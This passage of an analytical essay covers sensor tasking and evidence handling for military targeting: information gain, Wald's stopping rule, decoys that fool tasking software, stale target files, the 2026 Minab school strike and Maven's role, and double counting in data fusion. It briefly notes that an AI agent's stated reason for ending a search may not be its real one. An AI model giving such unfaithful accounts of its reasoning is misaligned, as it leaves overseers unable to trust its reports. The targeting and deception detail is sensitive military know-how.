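Information gain is also only a stand-in for what the approver needs. *Inferential Moments of Uncertain Multivariable Systems* (2023) points out that the most informative look does not always reduce the error in a probability the most, and proposes ranking looks by the expected squared change in that probability instead. Both measures favor look B here, with an expected squared change of 0.086 for look B and 0.016 for look A.

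McEneaney, Oran and Cavender, in *Value-Based Control of the Observation-Decision Process*, go further and argue that planners should compare looks by their value to the combat operation, less their cost. Suppose staff drop a suspected target from consideration when its probability of being military falls below 20%, and the approver will not permit a strike below 90%. Look A cannot take the probability past either limit, so it cannot change the decision. Look B would lead staff to drop 325 of the 1,000 compounds, of which 300 are civilian and 25 are military. The other 675 would have a 70% probability of being military and need more evidence. Planners desperate to stop rocket fire might weigh the 25 missed military compounds heavily, and a measure in bits would not reflect that.

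### Positive testing in people and language models

People often choose a look like A. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted the rule. Most people guessed something like "numbers increasing by two" and tested it with sets such as 6, 8, 10. The answer was always yes, because the real rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have revealed the mistake. Only six of 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) reports that those six had proposed 1.79 sets that broke their own current guess for every set that fitted it, while the rest had proposed 0.24.

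Wason took this as evidence that people seek confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave a more charitable account, in which people follow a positive test strategy and examine cases where they expect to find the property of interest. A positive test can still prove a guess wrong, so this differs from avoiding bad news. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", someone testing "increasing by two" with 1, 3, 5 would have been told no. But Wason's rule was so broad that every positive test was bound to succeed. When a guess is too broad instead of too narrow, only positive tests can expose it. Klayman and Ha concluded that the strategy is a good general approach under realistic conditions but misleads people in certain kinds of task.

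The same is true at the compound. Suppose a drone would see a launch rail in the yard at 40% of military compounds and at 1% of civilian ones. Looking for the rail is a good positive test of the rocket theory, because a sighting would raise the theory's probability from 50% to 98%. The expected gain is 0.21 bits, more than four times that of look A. Look A is weaker because armed men are almost as common at civilian compounds, so the staff, like Wason's participants, would keep getting positive results whether or not they were right.

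Klayman and Ha argue that people fall back on positive testing when they lack specific information or a task is mentally demanding. Staff working on an unfamiliar site under time pressure face both conditions. People tested more widely in experiments that gave them more opportunities to test and put less pressure on them to answer quickly.

Replacing the staff with a language model does not remove the habit. Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 models a version of Wason's task with up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing, and all of them tended to propose sets that fitted their current guess. One model, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, proposed about seven such sets for every one that did not fit. The models are older and weaker than today's best, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. But greater ability alone may not remove the habit. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen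 models solved the task more often, but their tests were no less one-sided.

Jhaveri and colleagues improved the models' results by changing the instructions. One change came from earlier experiments with people, in which psychologists replaced "yes" and "no" with two invented labels, DAX for sets that followed the rule and MED for all others. Participants treated these as two rules to discover, ran positive tests on both, and did much better. The other change was a prompt to construct a test that was opposite in some respect to the last one. Among the models that reason before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. A tasking agent could similarly treat "packing house" as a theory of its own and list the signs that would support it. The list would probably include farmers and children, even if nobody told the agent to doubt the rocket theory. Nobody has yet shown that the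 gain carries over from number puzzles to sensor tasking.

### How accurate looks produce a misleading record

Collection is adaptive when earlier results determine where the next sensor goes. This usually saves flying time, but it can distort the record even if every observation is correct. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that if a collector tends to return to options that have done well so far, the average recorded for each option will tend to be too low.

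Their smallest example fits two compounds. Suppose that armed men are present at each on half of all days. A drone looks once at each, and then takes a third look at whichever compound showed armed men, or at the first compound if the results were the same. With true rates a and b for the two compounds, the expected error in the first compound's recorded rate is:

error = −½ × a × (1 − a) × b

With both rates at 50%, the recorded rate averages about 44%, an error of −6.25 percentage points. The error arises because early sightings affect whether the drone looks again. If it happens to see armed men at the first compound, it goes back, and the second look tends to pull the average down towards the truth. If it sees nobody there but sees armed men at the other compound, it never returns, and the record stays at zero. A real rocket store that was quiet during its first look could drop out of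 consideration this way.

That result applies to a compound that staff picked in advance and to a fixed number of looks. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that the error can go the other way when the data also determine which option people study. A target list works like this, because staff put forward the compounds with the strongest records. In the same example, suppose staff always report the compound with the higher recorded rate after three looks. That rate averages 69%, although armed men are present at each compound only half the time. Stopping collection once the results look good enough also raises the recorded rate.

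So the same three looks understate activity at a typical compound and overstate it at the one that reaches the approver. A full Bayesian calculation is much less vulnerable to this distortion. If staff start from a sound prior and include every look, even those that found nothing, the order in which the drone made them does not distort the estimate. The distortion returns if a file contains only the sightings, or only an average for the compound that ranked highest. It could spread if engineers later train the tasking system on such records.

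### Weather and sensor type

Cloud cover can determine which images a satellite takes before anyone considers what they would show. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has flown software that tilts a satellite to look about 500 kilometres ahead, finds the clouds, and chooses where to point the camera as the satellite passes over. According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), this takes 60 to 90 seconds with no human involvement. If the ground ahead is under cloud, the satellite cancels the image and keeps the storage for another target. This saves a lot of storage, because clouds can block the view of optical satellites up to two-thirds of the time.

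Cloud cover varies by time of day and place, which creates a problem for a targeting staff. If cloud builds up over the market town on most afternoons, a satellite that skips cloudy scenes will collect mostly morning images. Each cancellation makes sense on its own, but together they would leave out the hours when children arrive. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Asset New Observing Systems Flight Demonstration*, report that satellites measuring the atmosphere over large pixels get usable data from closer to 1% of attempts in the cloudy seasons of the Amazon, Central Africa and Borneo. Cameras with small pixels should do better, because they can use smaller gaps in the cloud.

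Good software can partly make up for observations lost to weather. The scheduling system that Chien and colleagues describe automatically issues a replacement request when weather spoils an observation. DOMINO-E reviews its plan regularly, for example once a day, and can reassign the missing area to a different group of satellites. Neither step ensures that the replacement image is taken at the same time of day. The request for the compound would have to specify "between three and five in the afternoon", or the system could count a clear picture taken at nine in the morning as a success.

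A planner can also switch sensors, but this changes which signs are available. On a cloudy afternoon, radar would still show whether vehicles were in the yard, but it would hardly distinguish children from adults. If radar is the only option, signs involving vehicles replace look B on the list. The choice of signs also depends on which sensors are in supply. Chien and colleagues note that most commercial satellites able to analyse images on board carry mainly visible-light cameras, so an agent that depends on them will tend to favour signs that show up in daylight under clear skies. A drone fleet with good night cameras would favour signs visible at night, as it did at the compound.

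### Decoys and concealment

An enemy, unlike the weather, can respond to the tasking system. The expected gain from an observation depends on how often the sign being sought appears at military and civilian sites, and the enemy can change both frequencies.

A drone would see a launch rail at 40% of military compounds and 1% of civilian ones. If the group puts dummy rails in enough farmyards to raise the civilian figure to 10%, a sighting should raise the probability that a compound is military from 50% to only 80%. Staff who don't know about the dummies will still calculate 98%. If the group also covers its real rails, so that a drone sees them at only 10% of military compounds, a sighting doesn't change the probability. The ranking program will keep sending drones to look for rails until somebody corrects the numbers.

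Look B is open to the same kind of manipulation. A group that learned that the sight of children takes a compound off the target list could store its rockets where families live. Look B would become less informative than look A only if the group did this at more than a third of its sites. That is much harder than putting a few dummy rails in farmyards, and it would endanger the families. In general, staff can place more trust in signs that are hard to fake. Staging daily deliveries by farmers for a month would take a lot of people and produce, while a wooden rail takes an afternoon to build.

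Predictable tasking makes deception easier, because the group needs to act only where and when it expects to be observed. If it knows when a satellite will pass, it can keep trucks under cover for those few minutes. An automatic tip-and-cue rule is easier still to exploit. If a call from a listed phone always brings a drone within half an hour, the group can discover this by making a few calls and watching the sky. It can then use the phone at a packing house while it moves rockets elsewhere. The drone's video of the packing house would be genuine, but a decoy call would have prompted the flight.

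An enemy group could exploit each ranking objective in a different way. If the system maximises priority-weighted coverage, the group would imitate something high on the commander's list, such as an air defence radar. If it maximises detections, the group would offer plenty of easy sightings. If it maximises information gain, it favours cases with a probability near 50%, so the group could fill an area with ambiguous sites to use up the drones' time. Choosing some looks at random would make all of these tricks less reliable. An enemy who watches for long enough can also learn human planners' habits, but a fixed program repeats its response more exactly and may do so across a whole front.

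### When software chooses better than people

Software has a clear advantage when there are many possible looks, little time, and an objective that matches what staff want to know. The cloud-avoiding satellite, for example, has about a minute to choose a target while moving at 7.5 kilometres per second, and a clear image is plainly better than a picture of cloud. Software is also well suited to fitting 200 imaging tasks into the viewing windows of three satellites.

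The published results do not measure the size of this advantage over people. Wang and colleagues compared their method with other algorithms, as did Leiva-Vélez and colleagues. They found that new programs beat older ones. A test against experienced collection managers, using the same requests and sensors, would be more useful to a commander deciding how much to delegate.

Software should also choose better than people between looks A and B, provided that someone supplies sound estimates for both. It can make the comparison in a fraction of a second and repeat it for thousands of compounds without tiring, and it will not prefer the gate because armed men fit the story the staff already have in mind. This advantage depends entirely on the objective. A program rewarded for confirmed signs would choose look A at every compound, whereas human planners would probably vary and might send at least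 a few drones in the afternoon.

People are more useful where the list of explanations may be incomplete. Information gain can be calculated only for the explanations and signs that someone has entered. If the list contains only "rocket store" and "empty building", video of trucks being loaded at night looks like very strong evidence of a rocket store, because nobody loads trucks at an empty building. An officer who knows the town might add "packing house", and the same video would then count for much less. A language model with wide general knowledge might suggest it too, and could suggest explanations for every site on the list, which a small staff could not do. Until "packing house" is on the list, a ranking program has no basis for sending a drone over the compound in the afternoon, even if it calculates every gain correctly.

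## Deciding when to stop looking and when to look again

Even a well-chosen look can mislead the approver if staff repeat it until they get the answer they expect. Staff can also err by relying on an old answer for years without checking it. A collection plan therefore needs a rule for when to stop looking, and a target file needs a date by which somebody looks again.

### Three stopping rules

Suppose a drone photographs the yard of a suspected site once a day, and recognition software searches each image for rocket crates. The software reports crates on 50% of looks at a military site and on 5% of looks at a civilian site, where it has mistaken something else for a crate. One site in ten is military. Assume for now that the looks are independent, unlike the successive nights of video at the compound.

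The simplest rule fixes the number of looks in advance. The drone makes ten looks regardless of the results, and staff send the site forward as a target only if the software reports crates in at least three of them.

Another rule is to stop at the first confirmation. The drone returns up to ten times, but staff end the search as soon as the software reports crates. This seems efficient, because more flights over the same site would take drone time from other requests.

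Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, devised a third rule in 1943, when the US military wanted to test munitions with fewer trials. In his sequential test, staff keep a running likelihood ratio. Here they multiply it by 10 after each hit (50% divided by 5%) and by 0.53 after each miss (50% divided by 95%). They stop when the ratio crosses either of two limits, one for the military explanation and one against it:

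upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

In these formulas, α is the share of civilian sites that staff are willing to send forward by mistake, and β is the share of military sites they are willing to drop. Staff can also set the limits from the probabilities they want. If the approver needs a 90% probability that a site is military, and staff will drop it once that probability falls to 1%, prior odds of 1 to 9 put the limits on the likelihood ratio at 81 and 1/11 (about 0.09). Two hits in a row raise the ratio to 100, and the site goes forward. Four misses lower it to 0.08, and staff drop the site. After a mixture of hits and misses, the drone usually has to keep flying.

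The results for 1,000 sites, of which 100 are military, are very different:

| Rule | Average looks per site | Military sites sent forward | Civilian sites sent forward | Share that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first hit, within ten looks | 7.4 | 100 | 361 | 22% |
| Ten looks, at least three hits | 10 | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| Wald's test, limits of 81 and 1/11 | 5.2 | 93 | 5 | 95% |

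Wald's test needs the fewest looks because it stops early on sites where nothing turns up, which is most of them. Stopping at the first hit keeps the drone returning to those sites until the software reports a false hit. That rule still appeals to a commander under rocket fire because it misses almost no military sites, while Wald's test misses about seven.

### What a single hit is worth

A civilian site has a 95% chance of passing one look without a false alarm, but only a 60% chance of passing ten:

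chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

An approver who receives a file with one image of crates, and no mention of other looks, would naturally treat it as the result of a single look. The prior odds and likelihood ratio are the same as for night loading at the compound, so the approver would again estimate a 53% chance that the site is military. The true probability is about 22%, because hits come from 361 civilian sites as well as 100 military ones.

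Even 22% is only an average. If the hit came on look number n, the drone had already made n − 1 looks that found nothing, and each of them counts against the military explanation:

odds = (1/9) × 10 × 0.53ⁿ⁻¹

| Look on which the first hit came | Probability that the site is military |
|---|---|
| 1st | 53% |
| 3rd | 24% |
| 5th | 8% |
| 10th | 0.3% |

A site with nine misses followed by a hit is therefore much less likely to be military than a site nobody has looked at. Its image of crates could be identical to one taken on a first look. Stopping at the first hit does no harm if the approver also receives the misses and counts them, but it would then be hard to justify sending a file forward after nine misses.

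### When errors repeat

In practice, errors often persist from one look to the next. If the software mistakes a stack of irrigation pipe for rocket crates on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, since the pipe is still there. In the extreme case, where every look at a site repeats the first result, 50 military sites and 45 civilian sites produce hits. The same 95 sites then go forward under all three rules, and 53% of them are military.

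Correlated errors therefore make the first-hit rule less misleading, because extra looks no longer give a civilian site extra chances of a false alarm. They make the other two rules much worse. Staff running Wald's test as if the looks were independent would see two hits, calculate a probability of 92%, and send forward 45 civilian sites instead of five. The first-hit rule does better still if only the false alarms repeat, because the pipe stays in place while real crates come and go. It then sends forward 100 military and 45 civilian sites, or 69% military.

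Staff can reduce the problem by changing the sensor or the angle between looks. A radar image or a low-angle photograph is less likely to repeat the mistake about the pipe than another overhead picture. Staff can also give repeated looks less weight, though they would need past data to know how much less. The same caution applies to written reports that share one source.

### Agents that decide when they have enough

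A designer can give a tasking agent limits like Wald's or instruct it to collect until it has sufficient evidence. With the looser instruction, the language model reads each result and decides whether to write another collection requirement, possibly without calculating a likelihood ratio. If its goal is to find a rocket store, a hit completes the task and a miss is a reason to continue, so the agent may follow the first-hit rule even though nobody chose it.

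People also stop too early, as most of Wason's participants did when they announced a wrong rule. An agent's stopping decisions could be easier to inspect than a person's, because software can log every result and the model's stated reason for ending the search. However, that reason may not be the real one, and a fluent explanation that the evidence is "sufficient" can't replace a numerical measure of the evidence.

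In a safer design, the model could suggest signs and sensors, while a conventional program keeps the running ratio and ends the search at limits that staff set before the first look. If the search ends because the drone has run out of fuel or the strike is due, the program should record that too. Stopping for these reasons does not favour either explanation, but it can leave the probability well short of either limit.

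### Expiry dates for target files

Even a careful search shows only what a site was like at the time. A compound that held rockets in 2016 may have passed to a vegetable dealer in 2018. Revalidation means using new collection to check that an existing target still matches its file. An expiry date makes this check compulsory, because the target comes off the strike list on that date and stays off until somebody revalidates it.

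The right interval depends on how fast such sites change. Suppose 2% of military buildings pass to civilian use each year, and a file was 99% certain when analysts wrote it. After t years without a new look:

P(still military) = 0.99 × 0.98ᵗ

The probability falls below 90% during the fifth year and reaches 81% after ten. An approver who requires 90% would need these files to expire within about four and a half years. A file on a mobile launcher's position might have to expire within hours.

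Lowering the probability as the evidence ages also changes where a tasking system that maximises information gain sends its sensors. At 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so a look at the site can gain at most that much information on average, and the system will nearly always send its sensors elsewhere. At 81%, that limit rises to 0.70 bits. A system that stores the original 99% and never lowers it could leave an old file unchecked indefinitely, even though its ranking formula works as intended.

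The US military does not appear to set a fixed expiry date for every target. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that a target in the database may not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike. Former military leaders interviewed by Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that reviewers usually check the list 24 to 48 hours beforehand. US doctrine also includes target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes this step as optional. In such a system, most checking happens in the last days before a war, when staff have the least time for it.

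### The school at Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Saturday is a school day there. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that teachers phoned parents to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran. Many children were still at the school when the missiles came. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

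The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March, citing people briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings, that Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data still labelled the school building as a military target, and that officers at US Central Command used this data to create the strike coordinates. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites one person who said the building was listed as a factory, and another who knew only of an arms depot target in the same area. The file's exact wording is therefore uncertain, but the accounts agree that US staff did not know the building was a school.

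Satellites had recorded the change for about ten years. The Times found that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, nearby watchtowers disappeared, and three public entrances opened. Images also showed blue and pink walls and a sports field on the asphalt. The Post found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, showing people in front of the building.

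Minab therefore differs from the invented compound, which no sensor observed by day. At Minab the evidence existed but did not reach the target file. New satellite tasking might not have been necessary, since an analyst could have compared old and recent images or, as Albergotti points out, searched the internet. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

In 2019 at least one American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected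 the entry. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If he is right, revalidating the school meant something less than checking it against new evidence.

The age of the imagery explains only part of this. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the pictures used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had been up for at least three years, so the pictures probably showed a separate building with its own entrances. Somebody still had to recognise that, or compare the pictures with older ones.

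### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence on their Iranian targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises the CNN report, states that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts and that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old information. A later CNN article, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Neither account specifies whether an alert appeared on the school's own entry or applied to the target list more generally.

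Time was short once the war had begun. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare a target's file with a recent image, checking 1,000 files would have taken about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, the Washington Post reports. Checking the first day's targets would have added modestly to that work, provided that enough trained analysts were available.

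A person familiar with US targeting told the Post that the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts at Central Command. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. An alert that commanders can dismiss is weakest when analysts are overloaded or scarce. If targets had carried an expiry date, commanders could still have chosen to strike, but somebody would have had to restore each expired target to the list.

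Another safeguard, the Pentagon's "no-strike list" of protected places such as schools and hospitals, was also out of date. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that this was well known and that Hegseth's cuts to the centre had stopped the work of updating the list. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm reduction teams by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team checked the Minab site before the strike.

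### The investigations

The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry had concluded by 11 March that the United States was responsible. An officer from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation and submitted findings in April, but Central Command kept them for further review. By early July nobody had ordered the standard third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence. According to Cohen, a US official said this was because the independent investigation had replaced that stage, but another source said both could have gone ahead at once. A full review of the imagery could have helped establish what pictures analysts already had of the school.

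Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the internal findings in September, citing Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the investigation. According to Artemy Kalinin's summary for the Ukrainian magazine *Focus*, *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), Bloomberg attributed the strike to faulty intelligence analysis, outdated satellite images and excessive trust in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources. People involved in the investigation said some Central Command staff had expected it to detect stale or contradictory intelligence by itself.

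The Pentagon had still not published its report by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays another Bloomberg story that the report had been almost finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until at least after the 3 November elections. The public had so far learned of its findings mainly from unnamed officials, some of whom may have had an interest in shifting blame between agencies.

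A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit it by accident. That is consistent with a wrong entry in the target database, since forces can aim accurately at a building that the database misdescribes. The mission also judged that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", which bears on the legal duty to verify a target. The US State Department said that it did not consider the report credible. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

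### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Early accounts mostly attributed the error to people rather than software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and described it as a common human mistake in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources in Semafor, including former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. They said the base had probably been on such a list for years, and that the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

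Their account of the original mistake is persuasive. The building had changed use by 2016 and an analyst flagged it in 2019, so it could have had the wrong label in 2026 even without a language model. There is a precedent from 1999, when the CIA supplied the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps, and an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people.

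Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. That is plausible, but the procedure his sources describe would have limited the benefit. Reviewers normally send a site for automated image comparison only after they notice an anomaly, so software that could have found the new walls would not have been run until someone suspected a change.

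Other evidence suggests AI played a larger role. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance while the United States was planning the campaign. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system. The Decoder reported that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of this establishes that Maven proposed the school. The Post's sources did not know whether the school was among the hundreds of locations that planners added in the final weeks, and a former senior official said he would be surprised if it had not already been on a list.

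Bloomberg's findings point to a different kind of responsibility, because staff who believed that Maven would catch old intelligence would have had less reason to check the date of an image themselves. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for detecting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. Both statements could be true even if the staff's expectation contributed to the deaths. If somebody had promised that Maven would make this check, the product would be partly at fault for the expectation; otherwise, the fault would lie in training and supervision. The published accounts do not establish whether anyone made such a promise.

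Software may also have contributed by increasing the number of targets. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended, and that their users may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, said the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If so, a faster system would make old errors more dangerous without creating new ones, because more outdated files would reach a commander each day.

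These accounts describe Maven as a tool for combining data and planning strikes. None reports that it controlled satellites or refused a request for a new image, and none shows an automated tasking system deciding against new collection at Minab. According to CNN's sources, alerts in the targeting platform indicated that another check was needed, and senior commanders went ahead without it.

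## Assembling the evidence for the approver

At Minab, satellites had photographed the school for years, but an analyst's note about it never reached the target database. Evidence can also be lost much earlier. Sensors may produce hours of video and hundreds of images, which software and people select from and summarise in several steps to make the short file an approver reads. Each step can remove the details that would show how one-sided the collection was.

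### Images that never reach the ground

Satellites take more pictures than their radio links can carry, so engineers have moved some of the sorting on board. An early example, the European satellite Φ-Sat-1, used a neural network to recognise cloudy images, which few analysts would need. According to *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025), such screening can reduce the number of images sent to Earth by up to about 67%.

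Newer designs make choices that are harder to defend. *EarthSight* (2025) describes a system that builds its onboard filters from users' current queries and rejects low-priority images as early as it can. The system cut the time within which 90% of images arrived from 51 minutes to 21. But if the only query about the compound concerned trucks, a picture of children in the yard would rank low. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small satellite that would send only the coordinates, confidence score and time of each aircraft it detects, which takes a few kilobytes instead of gigabytes. If the detector missed an aircraft, analysts would have no record of it, and they would have no picture in which to check a false detection.

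*Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an onboard filter meets conditions unlike its training data. The filter may give important images low scores or fill the radio link with unimportant ones. Either way, engineers on the ground lose some of the images that would have revealed the fault. The researchers call this a "self-blinding loop".

The researchers tested this with 577 images of a wildfire in southern California, sent over a link that could carry only 58. The important images were the 130 that showed badly damaged or destroyed buildings. The researchers arranged the images so that the filter's ranking grew steadily worse. An ordinary filter delivered 32 important images, and one that knew the right answers delivered 54. Their system, which protects some images from the ranking as soon as the filter looks unreliable, delivered 40. Reserving a fixed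 share of the link for images chosen without the filter gave an unbiased sample but delivered 28, fewer than the ordinary filter. The test covers one disaster in a deliberately unfavourable order, so it demonstrates the problem without measuring how common it is.

*Space AI* (2025) recommends that onboard systems keep the raw data whenever they are uncertain. This helps only if the software can detect when it is uncertain. By the end of the wildfire test, the filter was giving unimportant images an average score of 0.9998 out of 1.

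### Looks that found nothing

Suppose that on the second night the drone crew had also checked the compound's gate for armed men and seen nobody. A record that a sensor looked for something and did not find it is called a negative report. By the earlier estimates, an empty gate would cut a 50% probability to 25%. But the collection requirement was about trucks, so the screeners would have had no reason to log the gate, and the approver would still be working from 50%.

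A negative report is hard to use without a note of how clear the sensor's view was. If a tree hid the guards' post half the time, the empty gate would lower the probability only to about 46%. If the camera was pointing at the shed, the probability would stay at 50%. A file with no entry about guards is consistent with all of these cases, and with nobody having checked that night.

Staff easily lose negative reports because most steps in the process begin with a detection. Recognition software sends an alert when it finds something, and a cue follows a positive report. A target folder describes what analysts believe is at the site. Its basic entries under NATO doctrine, such as location and function, offer no obvious place to record that a sensor found nothing.

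Refused requests can disappear too. Suppose an analyst asked for an afternoon flight and the collection staff turned it down because a patrol elsewhere had a higher priority. The approver could learn from the refusal that somebody thought the daylight hours mattered and that a shortage of drones had left them unobserved, though it would be no evidence of what was in the shed. But the refusal would probably be in the collection staff's schedule or chat log, which the analysts writing the package might never open.

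The package may also omit the reason for each look. The drone flew from ten until two because of one call at eleven, and an approver who knew this could ask about other hours. Without the reason, three nights of video seem to be a deliberate study of the compound's routine. A tasking agent may order a look after a long series of intermediate results, so its log would need to include those results as well as the order. Anduril's Lattice records who or what created each task, but identifying the creator does not explain why the look seemed worthwhile.

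### Hollow agreement after tip and cue

Approvers naturally trust a conclusion more when several sensors support it. Take another suspected site, with a 10% prior probability of being military. An intercept places a member of the armed group nearby, a drone crew reports suspicious vehicles, and a satellite analyst describes the site as consistent with rocket storage. Each report, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 4. The combined result depends on how the reports are related:

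all three independent: (1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a probability of 88%

second and third merely repeat the first: (1/9) × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 31%

A report can repeat what an earlier document said even if nobody copied the text. The drone crew may call ordinary trucks suspicious because their tasking described the site as a possible rocket store. The satellite analyst may have read the crew's report before opening the image. Two sensors can also record the same event. If the man at the compound drives for the packing house and phones when his truck is ready, his call will coincide with the loading whether or not he has anything to do with rockets.

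Tip and cue makes all of this more likely, but a cue doesn't make the second sensor's evidence worthless. If a drone sent by a call films a launch rail, the rail is as good a sign as it would have been on a routine flight. The correct ratio for a later report takes the earlier ones into account:

ratio = P(report if military, given earlier reports) / P(report if civilian, given earlier reports)

Suppose this ratio is 1.5 for each of the second and third reports. The ratios then multiply to 9, and the probability is 50%. To estimate that ratio, analysts need to know what prompted each look and what the observer had been told. If a package lists three sensors but leaves out the cues, the approver has no way to choose between 31%, 50% and 88%.

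Even the first report about the compound, the call, is easy to count twice. The 10% prior already includes it, because that figure came from compounds the staff had noticed through similar calls. If an analyst then entered the call as separate evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, the estimate would rise to 31% before the drone took off.

### How data fusion guards against double counting

Engineers who work on data fusion, which combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate, have long studied this problem. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the example of two systems that hold the same estimate and take turns sending it to each other, each treating what it receives as new evidence. If the typical error in a truck's position starts at 120 metres, the calculated error falls to 10 metres after ten exchanges, although no sensor has observed the truck again.

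The simplest guard is to send only what is new. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises systems to exchange the difference between each new measurement and its predicted value, instead of a full estimate that may already contain the other system's data. Where the overlap is unknown, the textbook recommends covariance intersection, a method of combining estimates that does not assume they are independent. For a single quantity, with variances P_A and P_B (the variance is the average squared error), the rule is:

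1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B, with ω between 0 and 1

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Combining them as if they were independent would give a variance of 0.5, which is unjustified if both contain the same error. Covariance intersection uses weights that add up to one, so the variance stays at 1.

A similar rule for the three reports would raise each likelihood ratio to the power of one third before multiplying. The result is 4, which gives a probability of 31%. That is right if the reports are copies, but if they are independent, the rule discards two reports' worth of evidence and gives the approver 31% when the correct figure is 88%. A commander under rocket fire might not accept that loss. Methods that use partial knowledge of the overlap should do better, but *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection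 Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes several such cases as still under active research.

The textbook's last safeguard is to compare the errors a system predicts with the errors found in later measurements. This works for a moving truck, because the next radar return shows where the truck went, but staff have no comparable measurement of whether a shed holds rockets. The established methods also mostly handle numbers such as position and speed, while much of a target package is prose. A language model summarising three reports from the same source could easily present them as three confirmations unless each report is labelled with its original source.

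### Iraq's chemical weapons

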